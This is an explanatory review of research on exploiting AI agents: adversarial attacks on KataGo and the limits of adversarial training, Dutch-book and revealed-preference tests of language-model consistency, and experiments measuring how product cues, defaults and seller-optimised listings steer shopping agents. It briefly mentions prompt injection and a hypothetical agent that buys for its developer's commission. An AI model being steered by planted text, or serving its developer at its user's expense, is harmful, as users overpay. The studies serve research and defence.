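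- A third program used a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network mainly combined information from neighbouring points, and its developer had suggested that this might explain the trouble with large rings.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits by the program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
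| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a sequence that relies on capturing one in return. That capture is forbidden because it would repeat an earlier position, and the attacker rescues a group that had seemed dead.

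The defences made attacks harder. The ring attack on the December 2023 network succeeded in only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*. The attacker with the long ring won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. But this attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power behind the defended program, and the December 2023 network already plays at a superhuman level with 512 visits.

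By the end of the nine-round defence, the program beat all eight earlier attackers, but small changes to the ring of stones were enough to fool it again. People hardly notice these changes because they defend against every version in the same way. The program seems to have learned to recognise particular rings rather than a general way to tell whether a ring is safe.

The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that KataGo's network type is the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training a program against itself is a cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots rarely creates positions that expose those blind spots. But their transformer was weaker than KataGo, and they don't rule out that a much deeper one would be safe.

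A network that combines transformer layers with the usual kind did better, but in an easier test. In *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), this mixed network and an ordinary one played 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. The attacker beat the ordinary network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24% of the time. The test was easier because the attacker had no further training against the new network, whereas retrained attackers defeated the other defences.

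These tests covered programs from 2022 to 2024. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions ongoing training on blind spots through 2025. In August 2026, KataGo's developers began moving its main training run to transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. KataGo's strength ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure ordinary play and not the best-response gap. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against freshly trained attackers, so it's unclear whether the ring attack still works on them.

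Tseng and colleagues still think training could work with a large enough variety of attacks. The main obstacle in their nine-round experiment was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. They also suggest practising against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while attackers study it, so that the policy is no longer fixed.

Training attackers and defenders together has since shown some promise for language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) compared training defenders against attackers that kept improving with training them against frozen attackers. The defenders facing improving attackers learned fastest and were the most robust in separate tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The Go results suggest adding a harder test, training a new attacker against the finished defender.

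### When it pays to be predictable

In all of these games, whatever the opponent won, the agent lost, so the agent could gain nothing by revealing its policy. Revealing it can help when both sides can benefit from a deal, because an opponent who knows the agent's rule is fixed may have no better choice than to accept its terms.

Suppose a lamp is worth $50 to the user and costs the seller $20 to supply. A flexible agent buys whenever the user gains anything, so a seller who knows this asks $49 and leaves the user $1 better off. Another agent has a $25 limit that it can't change. A seller who knows this charges $25, because a $5 profit is better than no sale, and the user gains $25.

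Gilboa and Samet made a similar argument in 1989 about a simple player who repeatedly meets a cleverer one. If the cleverer player knows that the simple one can't deviate from its strategy, the simple one can force better terms.

Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor every day. If one gives way, it earns 1 and the other earns 3. If neither gives way, both earn 0. One robot always drives on because its program allows nothing else. The other can learn and plan, and its best plan is to give way every day, because blocking the corridor would earn it 0 and couldn't teach the first robot to behave differently.

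A known rule of ignoring threats similarly gives opponents less reason to make them. For example, a seller might demand $20 and threaten to file a false complaint. If making the threat costs the seller $1 of their time, it is worthwhile only when the chance of payment is above 5%.

Some sellers will still make the threat, and ignoring a threat costs the user $30 on average in that example. An agent that always pays and attracts ten threats a year would lose $200. An agent that never pays would lose less only if its rule reduced the number of threats to six or fewer.

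A fixed rule can fail to bring these benefits for several reasons:

- **The other side doesn't know the rule or doesn't believe it.** A developer can raise the $25 limit with a software update, so a seller who expects an update may hold out for more.
- **The other side can't adapt.** If neither robot is able to give way, they block each other every day and both earn 0. A program that sends the same threat to thousands of agents won't stop because one of them never pays.
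- **The other side has something better to do.** A seller with another customer at $40 will ignore an offer of $25, and the user goes without a lamp worth $50 to them.
- **The designer sets the rule badly.** Suppose the lamp is equally likely to cost the seller $20 or $30. With a limit of $21, the agent buys only half the time and gains $14.50 on average, whereas with a limit of $31 it always buys and gains $19.
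- **Carrying out the threat is profitable in itself.** A rival shop might file the false complaint simply to take the user's business away from a competitor, whether or not the agent would ever pay.

An opponent's best reply may also be one the designer never intended. Timber Hill's program followed its rule as faithfully as the robot in the corridor, but the best reply to it was to push up the price and sell. Similarly, a seller who knows that an agent ignores threats could call the $20 a cancellation fee, which the agent would pay if it had another rule for paying small fees.

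## How consistent are the forecasts and preferences of language models?

An opponent can make a sure profit from a language model if two of its answers contradict each other. Suppose a shopping agent built on a language model estimates in one conversation that a lamp has a 70% chance of arriving on time, and in another that it has a 40% chance of arriving late or never. At least one of these numbers is wrong, and we can tell before the delivery date. Researchers have checked both the forecasts and the preferences of language models for such contradictions.

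### Betting against stated probabilities

In 1937, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that covers every contradiction of this kind. As in logical induction, a bettor can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at the agent's stated probabilities. The bettor can guarantee a profit if and only if no probability distribution fits all the stated numbers. In the lamp example, the bettor sells the agent both tickets for a total of $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

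Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 otherwise. The largest guaranteed profit is then

max over b of min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

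The total stake needs a limit because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. Maximizing the profit under this limit is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. In the lamp example, the bettor sells half of each ticket and makes 5 cents per dollar staked.

In one of their examples, a model gave a 0.4000 chance that a stock would fall by up to one standard deviation the next day, and a 0.3833 chance that it would hold steady or rise by less than one. It gave 0.8167 for the two ranges combined, although its separate answers add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each separate range for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either range, the winning ticket pays what the bettor owes on the one they sold. Otherwise no ticket pays. In both cases, the bettor keeps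 0.011 per unit staked.

The same figure shows how far the answers are from being consistent. Shifting each of the three probabilities by 0.011 would make them add up, and no smaller shift would. A logical inductor's errors about a distant digit of π can be excused because the digit is hard to compute, but here the model only had to add two numbers.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for 100 stock-days in total. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges covered all possible returns, and they asked about each range and every combination of two or three, 14 events in all. They put each question in a separate session because real questions often come from users in different conversations.

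The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold among the 15 models. It averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in guaranteed profit but only 32 in accuracy.

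Next-day returns are so hard to predict that even an excellent forecaster couldn't score much better, which probably explains much of the narrow range. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. But a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

The researchers ran their other experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became less consistent when they added questions about two stocks together. Adding questions can't lower the guaranteed profit, because the bettor can ignore the new tickets, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions each. In the linked sets, the probabilities of four events had to add up to the probability of a fifth. For example, the chance that stock A falls sharply must equal the sum of the chances that it does so while stock B lands in each of its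 four ranges. The guaranteed profit was about 0.1 cents per dollar higher for the linked sets than for sets without such a constraint, and about 0.2 cents higher when the links were between two days instead of two stocks.

Irrelevant remarks could matter more. The researchers added a note from the person asking, for example saying that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts less consistent, in some cases about ten times less consistent. A note giving the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% was among the most harmful. Suppose the model would otherwise give 40% to an event and 60% to its opposite, but moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, and a bettor can make 2 cents per dollar staked.

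When the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single query, the inconsistency almost disappeared. The model can apparently give consistent forecasts when the related questions appear together. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times.

These profits are hypothetical. To collect them, a bettor would need an agent that takes either side of a bet at exactly its stated probabilities and doesn't compare its trades across sessions. A fee of one cent per dollar staked would eliminate the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B, but not the average profit against Mistral Small 3.2. The measure also doesn't show how much a user would lose by following the forecasts, which depends on how wrong they are and how the user acts on them.

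### Choices on a budget

Economists look for contradictions in preferences by changing the prices an agent faces and recording what it buys. Suppose an agent has $12 a day for bulbs and batteries. On Monday, a bulb costs $1 and a battery $2, and the agent buys 2 bulbs and 5 batteries. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and it buys 5 bulbs and 2 batteries. The agent could have bought Tuesday's basket for only $9 on Monday, so it seems to prefer Monday's basket. But it could also have bought Monday's basket for only $9 on Tuesday, so it seems to prefer Tuesday's as well.

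These purchases violate the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. An agent reveals a preference for basket x over basket y if it buys x when it could have afforded y. If a chain of such preferences leads from x to y, GARP requires x to cost at least as much as y on the day the agent buys y.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function that increases with the quantity of each good. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that once an agent passes, no further test of the same purchases could show that it isn't maximising utility. Even an agent that follows the rule "spend half the money on each product" always passes, because its purchases maximise the number of bulbs times the number of batteries.

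Afriat also proposed an efficiency index, which measures how serious a violation is. A preference counts as revealed only if the other basket would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the highest e, up to 1, below which no contradiction remains. In the example it is 9/12, or 0.75, which is often interpreted to mean that the agent wastes up to a quarter of its money.

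The index can miss violations. Suppose the agent had bought 4 bulbs and 4 batteries on Tuesday. That basket would have cost exactly $12 on Monday, and Monday's basket would still have cost $9 on Tuesday, so the purchases violate GARP. But any e below 1 removes the contradiction, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random almost always avoids such ties.

Language models have done well on this test. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others, and found an average index above 0.997 in every area, higher than people achieved in similar experiments. But each task had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so there were few opportunities to catch a contradiction. Andrews also reports that Wen (2025) found that giving a model a role such as "economist" made violations considerably more common.

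### Consistent about portfolios, inconsistent about values

Other researchers ask models to choose between two options at a time, and their results seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of possible outcomes from a list of 510. They found that the choices were mostly transitive and fitted a utility function, and larger models were more consistent.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) also found mostly consistent choices. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer immediately with a single letter. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C. Eleven models did so at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5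 Haiku did so 86% of the time.

The models were much worse at ignoring how the researchers presented the options. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models nearly always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from most of their other tests by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The lowest score corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. A decoy exploits this kind of dependence, but it changes the final choice only when the model is fairly close to indifferent, since a 15-fold reduction would still leave odds of 1,000 to 1 at about 67 to 1.

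Other studies found more serious violations. According to Andrews, Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and found that models often broke them. He also reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed how to exploit models' inconsistent probabilities with Dutch books and their cyclic preferences with money pumps.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences carry over to slightly different options. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements and built a ladder from each, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. One ladder in *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from their research group, MINT, runs from a faint flicker of contentment, through being happy for ten minutes, to the most intense happiness of a person's life.

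When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time. They then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose each step over a given statement at least as often as it chose the step below, but on average the models did so all the way up the ladder for only 59.5% of ladder-statement pairs. For example, one version of GLM-4.5 chose a person's happiness over saving an alligator's life less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

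Differences in design explain much of the disagreement:

- **Strictness.** A single drop anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up had an independent 8% chance of a drop, only 61% of the combinations would pass. A drop from 95% to 90% also counts, even though the model still usually prefers the ladder's statement. Only a drop across 50% creates a cycle in its usual choices, which is what Buchanan and Foster counted.
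- **Subject.** Two numbers are easier to compare than two sentences about values. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on ladders about life and species but 38% on ladders about personal freedom.
- **New options.** Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function to choices from a fixed list. Ajayi and colleagues argue that such a fit is easy to achieve and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases.

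The models in the ladder study also look fairly orderly under looser measures. The best-fitting curve that never reversed direction explained an average of 93% of the variation in how often a model chose the ladder's statement. The studies' findings therefore agree that models' preferences are broadly stable but become less reliable when options are close together or hard to compare.

### The effect of extra reasoning

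Tak and colleagues found that models that reasoned more before answering violated the utility conditions less often. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning. The table shows how often a model's choices never dropped as the ladder rose, and how often they showed a statistically clear upward trend.

| Model | No drops, reasoning off | No drops, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
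|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% | 64% | 58% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% | 90% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% | 79% | 76% |

Reasoning made drops less common in five of the six models, but it also made a clear upward trend less common in all six. A model that always prefers the alligator, however happy the person is, has no drops and no trend. Part of the reduction in drops may therefore come from models giving the same answer at every step. Such answers are consistent, since someone may reasonably value a life above any ten minutes of happiness, but they mean that the frequency of drops alone can't show whether reasoning helps models weigh one thing against another.

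GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full-size GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning, so the table also doesn't support the idea that larger models are more consistent. But developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so comparing sizes within a family may not isolate the effect of size.

Reasoning may also bring a model's choices closer to its stated probabilities. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of having the condition but is more likely to diagnose the one who has it, its choices reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

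All four models did this to some extent in all four medical tasks. When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, learning whether the patient was really ill improved the researchers' predictions of its choices by 3% to 16%, depending on the task. With high reasoning, the improvement was smaller in every task, between 0.2% and 12%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities can be a useful guide to a model's behaviour, but developers should check them for each model and task.

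### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models will always be open to sure losses, however large the models become. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and outputs the likeliest or draws one at random. According to Goldstein, the likeliest answers to different questions can come from different views of the world.

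Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model names its price for tickets that pay $100. Three views of the chances influence its answers:

| View | Weight | Price of A | Price of B | Price of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| Second | 30% | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Third | 30% | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Likeliest answer | | $30 | $40 | $30 |

The most likely prices for A and for B both come from the first view. But the most likely price for "A or B" is $30, because the other two views both give that price and have a combined weight of 60%. A bettor can sell the model the separate tickets for $70, buy the combined ticket for $30, and keep $40 whatever happens. An agent that averaged the three views would give consistent prices of $21 for A, $25 for B and $46 for "A or B".

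Preferences can be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose a model gives 40% weight to the ranking ABC, from best to worst, and 20% each to BCA, CAB and CBA. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a weight of 60%. A company board that votes by majority can produce the same cycle. Drawing answers at random makes things worse, because the model can then give contradictory answers to the same question.

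Goldstein assumes the questions come in separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and make the next one consistent with them, much as GPT-OSS-120B did when it saw all 14 events together. He also assumes that answers to related questions reflect the same set of views, and that the model divides its weight among several views, none above 50%.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. A model could average the views internally, or in written reasoning, and then be almost certain to answer $21. Goldstein replies that training on varied text discourages such certainty. But GPT-OSS-120B rarely changed its answers in the stock experiment, so it was usually close to certain, and its forecasts were still inconsistent. This suggests that the inconsistency mostly had another cause. Goldstein's examples show how a next-word predictor can be exploitable, but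 not that every one must be.

Another reply is that a model which draws its answers at random is simply maximising utility with some noise. Buchanan and Foster prove that the usual way of drawing a word gives the same probabilities as choosing the option with the highest value of

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where uᵢ is the model's internal score for option i, εᵢ is random noise with a particular distribution, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Economists call this a random utility model. With scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C and a temperature of 1, the model picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. Its usual choices therefore have no cycle.

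Within a single question, however, this formula can fit any set of probabilities, so a good fit is as uninformative as it is for Shah's utility function, which fits any policy. The formula can be tested only if each option must keep the same score from one question to the next. Goldstein's example violates that condition. His model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. With fixed scores, it would then pick A over C 69% of the time, but it picks C over A 60% of the time.

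Real models partly meet the condition. In the portfolio experiment, a simple formula based on return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the seven open models' score gaps, once the researchers corrected for the order of the options. But the scores shifted when a third portfolio appeared. The random utility reply therefore works fairly well for narrow choices between clearly described options, and less well when the set of options changes.

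Noise in an agent's choices can also cost it money, even if its scores for the options are fixed. Suppose each swap carries a small fee and, with the fee taken into account, an agent accepts an offer to swap A for the worse option B 27% of the time and an offer to swap back 73% of the time. A trader who keeps repeating the offers will return the agent to A after about five offers on average, and will have collected two fees. The agent can prevent this by always choosing the option with the higher score.

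### Consistent agents with bad aims

Suppose a shopping agent always buys the lamp that earns its developer the highest commission. Its preferences have no cycles and no trader can drain its money through a series of trades, but its user overpays for every lamp. Andrews explains that an agent that passes all these tests acts as if it had some set of beliefs and some utility function, and both could be terrible. Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger, more consistent models sometimes had goals that people would reject.

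Developers can also choose which preferences a model has. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of a small Llama model towards two attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one more cautious, and the copies' choices closely matched their targets. Either attitude could suit one investor and harm another. Andrews therefore proposes penalising inconsistency during training in addition to using human feedback, which is still needed to give the model suitable aims.

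## How easily do sellers and web pages steer language-model agents?

Sellers write much of what a shopping agent reads about their products. Researchers measure how much this text affects an agent's choice by offering it two products, changing one detail on the page, and checking whether its choice changes.

For *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues built ABxLab, a program that sits between a website and an agent and alters the pages before the agent reads them. They used it to run over 80,000 trials with 17 language models in a simulated online shop. The agent started with two product pages open in separate tabs and had to decide which product was better and put it in the cart. It read the pages' text but saw no pictures.

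The researchers chose 50 pairs of products. The products in each pair came from the same category, and their ratings were within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale and their prices within 50%. Each pair appeared without a cue, with a cue on the first product and with a cue on the second. The researchers tested ten cues this way, for a total of 50 × 3 × 10 = 1,500 trials per model.

Some cues were endorsements, such as a top pick from the review site Wirecutter, and some were signs of popularity, such as "This product is a best seller!" Others were claims that the product was scarce or came with a benefit such as free shipping. Two were warnings, one that a newer version existed and the other that the buyer couldn't return the product.

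The researchers then repeated the experiment with pairs of products that had equal ratings, and again with pairs that matched in both rating and price. Thirty people each made 50 choices among the original pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a product was chosen.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Viewed first | Cue | Cue, equal ratings and prices |
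|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 9 | – | 4 | 10 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | −9 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | −2 | 31 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 17 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 83 | 13 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 89 | 1 | 0 |

Ratings influenced most of the models far more than they influenced people. GPT-4.1 Nano mostly bought whichever product appeared first. For people, only the cues had a statistically significant effect.

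Models differed less clearly from people in their responses to the cues themselves. On the original pairs, nine of the 17 models responded less to cues than people did. The large effects appeared when ratings and prices were equal, but the researchers didn't test people under those conditions.

The cue figures also average in some offers that change what the user gets. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" had the second-largest effect, after the Wirecutter endorsement and ahead of the best-seller claim. An agent that prefers two lamps for the price of one is making a good choice, so this part of the average doesn't measure steering.

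### Signs of a fixed order of priorities

A lower price raised o3's chance of choosing a product by 15 percentage points when ratings differed and by 83 points when ratings were equal. The cue had a much larger effect when prices were equal too. A lexicographic rule that checks rating first, then price, then the cue would produce this pattern.

A weighted sum could also produce some of this pattern, because no rating difference can offset the price difference when ratings are equal. A better test is whether a larger difference has a larger effect. In a weighted sum, saving $20 counts twice as much as saving $10. Cherep, Ma and colleagues gave six models a new set of pairs with a wider range of differences. Even when one product cost twice as much as the other, the effect on the models' choices was modest, and an extra point of rating rarely had much effect except on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers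 conclude that a small difference is enough to trigger a preference and that a larger one adds little.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues also added a sentence about the user to the agents' instructions. When they wrote that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents nearly always bought the product with the cue and mostly stopped responding to price and rating. Writing that the user had a tight budget or liked highly rated products had a similar effect. On their project page, they describe such preferences as acting "almost like hard rules".

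The rule isn't the same for every model. The effect of price on Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 33 to 20 points when ratings were equal, which doesn't fit a rule of deciding by price whenever ratings tie. A seller would therefore need to find out which model a customer's agent uses, or test a listing on several.

### Preselected products and newer models

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent bought six groceries, such as coffee and pasta, from a simulated shop with two products in each category. In a third of the 3,600 runs, the shop preselected one product in each category. In another third, it labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The cue favoured one product in each pair in half of these runs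 and the other product in the rest, so an agent that ignored the cue would pick the favoured product about half the time.

In *Nudging Decision Models* (2026), Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues adapted the experiment to three decision models, which pick from a list of options without writing text. Two of them, Microsoft's Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1, have version dates from autumn 2026.

| Model | Chose the preselected product | Chose the labelled product |
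|---|---|---|
| Six language models, no reasoning | 92% | 96% |
| Six language models, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |
| Jev | 99.9% | 82% |
| d1 | 99.4% | 96% |
| Decision-1 | 97.5% | 75% |

If an agent chooses the preselected product 92% of the time on average, moving the preselection from one coffee brand to the other cuts the first brand's chance of being bought from 92% to 8%. With Jev, the chance would fall from 99.9% to 0.1%. The tasks differed slightly between the two studies, so small differences between the language models and the decision models may not mean much.

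Neither result shows how much the users lost. In the language-model experiment, the user asked the agent to select its "preferred product" without giving any criteria. An agent with no reason to prefer either brand of coffee loses nothing by keeping the one already selected.

### When following a cue makes sense

A cue can also be useful evidence. Suppose two lamps look identical to the agent, and the better one has the best-seller badge 60% of the time. The agent should buy the lamp with the badge every time, because it will be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. So an agent that follows a badge in 100% of trials between similar products isn't necessarily making a mistake. The badge stops being evidence if any seller can add one for free, but an agent may have no way to know whether they can.

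Researchers can avoid this problem by using cues that carry little or no information. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) compared 14 models with people in a game about baskets of prizes. They had set out the rules in an earlier paper, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025). Each kind of prize is worth a set number of points, and players can see how many of each a basket contains only by spending points to uncover the numbers. If prize A is worth 20 points and prize B is worth 10, a basket with five A's and three B's is worth 130. A player who uncovered two numbers at 2 points each would earn 126 from it.

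In some rounds, the game suggested a basket at random and uncovered its largest number for free. With six baskets, a player choosing at random would pick the suggested one 17% of the time. The free number can justify choosing that basket somewhat more often. People took the suggestion 35% of the time when it came at the start and 25% when it came after they had chosen a basket.

Eight of the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini, took early suggestions significantly more often than people did. Many also took late suggestions more often than people did, between 42% and 77% of the time. But o3 Mini, which followed early suggestions more than people did, accepted only 7% of late ones. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, didn't differ significantly from people.

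With suggestions, people earned 171 to 174 points on average and most models earned 137 to 166. But several models earned only 143 to 158 even without suggestions, so generally poor play explains much of the gap.

Accepting a default led to much better results. The game offered the basket with the most prizes, which is often a good choice even though it ignores what each prize is worth. People chose this basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. GPT-4o and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models ended up with 175 to 179. An agent that accepts every default can therefore look very capable in a test where the defaults are good.

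A third cue reduced the points needed to uncover the numbers for one prize from 3 to 1. When that prize was not the most valuable, people still started with it 57% of the time, compared with 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for GPT-5 Mini. Starting with that prize is weaker evidence of a mistake than following the random suggestions, because it does save points.

### What a cue is worth in money

If an agent follows two cues every time, the choices alone can't show which one has more influence. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore raised the price of the product with the cue until the agent chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent chooses that product when it costs a fraction g more than the other one, the cue's price is

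the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ ½.

The study included 113,472 trials with seven language models, using headphones and coffee machines, and also tested Jev. The two products differed only in the cue and the price, with the same ratings and specifications. Each product carried the cue equally often and appeared first equally often. The table shows how much more the headphones could cost because of a single sentence.

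| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0.3% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

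For GPT-4o, the claim about 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, eight times as much as being nearly out of stock. The difference barely showed at equal prices, when GPT-4o chose the product with the customer claim every time and the one that was nearly out of stock 95% of the time.

The last row is the clearest evidence of steering. GPT-4o would pay 22% more for a product described by how many buyers keep it than for one described by how many return it, even though both descriptions meant that 1 in 10 buyers returns the product. This wording had no effect on Llama-3.3-70B or Jev. GPT-4o's choices didn't depend on whether a number appeared as a percentage or a fraction.

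GPT-4o treated endorsements partly as evidence. The label "Recommended by audio experts" on a coffee machine was worth only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for an endorsement from relevant experts. Jev never chose the coffee machine endorsed by audio experts when prices were equal.

A model that is very sensitive to price will have a low figure even if the cue strongly affects its choices. Suppose the cue adds k to a product's score and each extra 1% on the price subtracts λ. The two products tie when the price gap is k/λ percent, so that is what the cue is worth. Claude Sonnet, for example, favoured the endorsed headphones at equal prices but switched to the other pair when the endorsed ones cost 1.6% more. Weak sensitivity to price has the opposite effect. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the gap was 10%, so some of its cues seemed to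 be worth more than 110%.

The figures are also imprecise. Each category had only six pairs of products, and rewording the agent's task changed the value of GPT-4o's strongest cues by up to about 8 percentage points. For Jev, the claim about 10,000 customers was worth 2.0% when the products appeared as ordinary text and 10.8% when they appeared as structured data.

### Sellers and platforms that learn what works

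Sellers can benefit from this without understanding it, by trying different descriptions and keeping the ones that sell, or by copying successful competitors. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs of this in over six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini, as a stand-in for ChatGPT, make selection decisions about listings. They measured how much a listing's text helped another model predict those decisions, and whether this had changed over time.

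*Mecha-nudges for Machines* concludes that sellers are already changing their listings on a large scale in ways that influence AI agents. But its measure also rises if clearer descriptions make bad products easier to reject, and the paper doesn't try to establish whether sellers meant to influence agents.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, used a simulation to study what could happen if the marketplace learns as well. The model has six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent. The sellers decide how heavily to optimise their descriptions and how much to bid for a prominent position. The platform decides how much these bids count in its ranking, which products get badges, and whether to show decoys. The agent is a formula rather than a real language model. It gives each product the score

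U = αq − βp + B

where q is quality, p is price, α and β are their weights, and B is the combined effect of position, badges, decoys and optimised descriptions. The higher the score, the more likely the agent is to buy the product. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers learn by trial and error what earns them the most.

| Who learns | Change in what buyers gain |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
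| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When the sellers and the platform both learn, buyers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects added up. This is because the platform learns to sell the best positions, where optimised descriptions work best. When the platform ranks by quality instead, optimisation helps buyers slightly, because better sellers have higher margins and can afford to optimise more. With a fixed ranking rule, the sellers' optimisation still helps buyers when bids have a weight of two thirds, but harms them when the ranking ignores quality.

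These numbers depend on the biases that Affonso built into the agent, and the harm from joint learning disappears without them. Position bias alone accounted for a loss of 29.4%. Affonso based this bias on an experiment with real agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a page 77% of the time. The simulated agent also never improves, whereas a developer who noticed that users were overpaying could update a real one.

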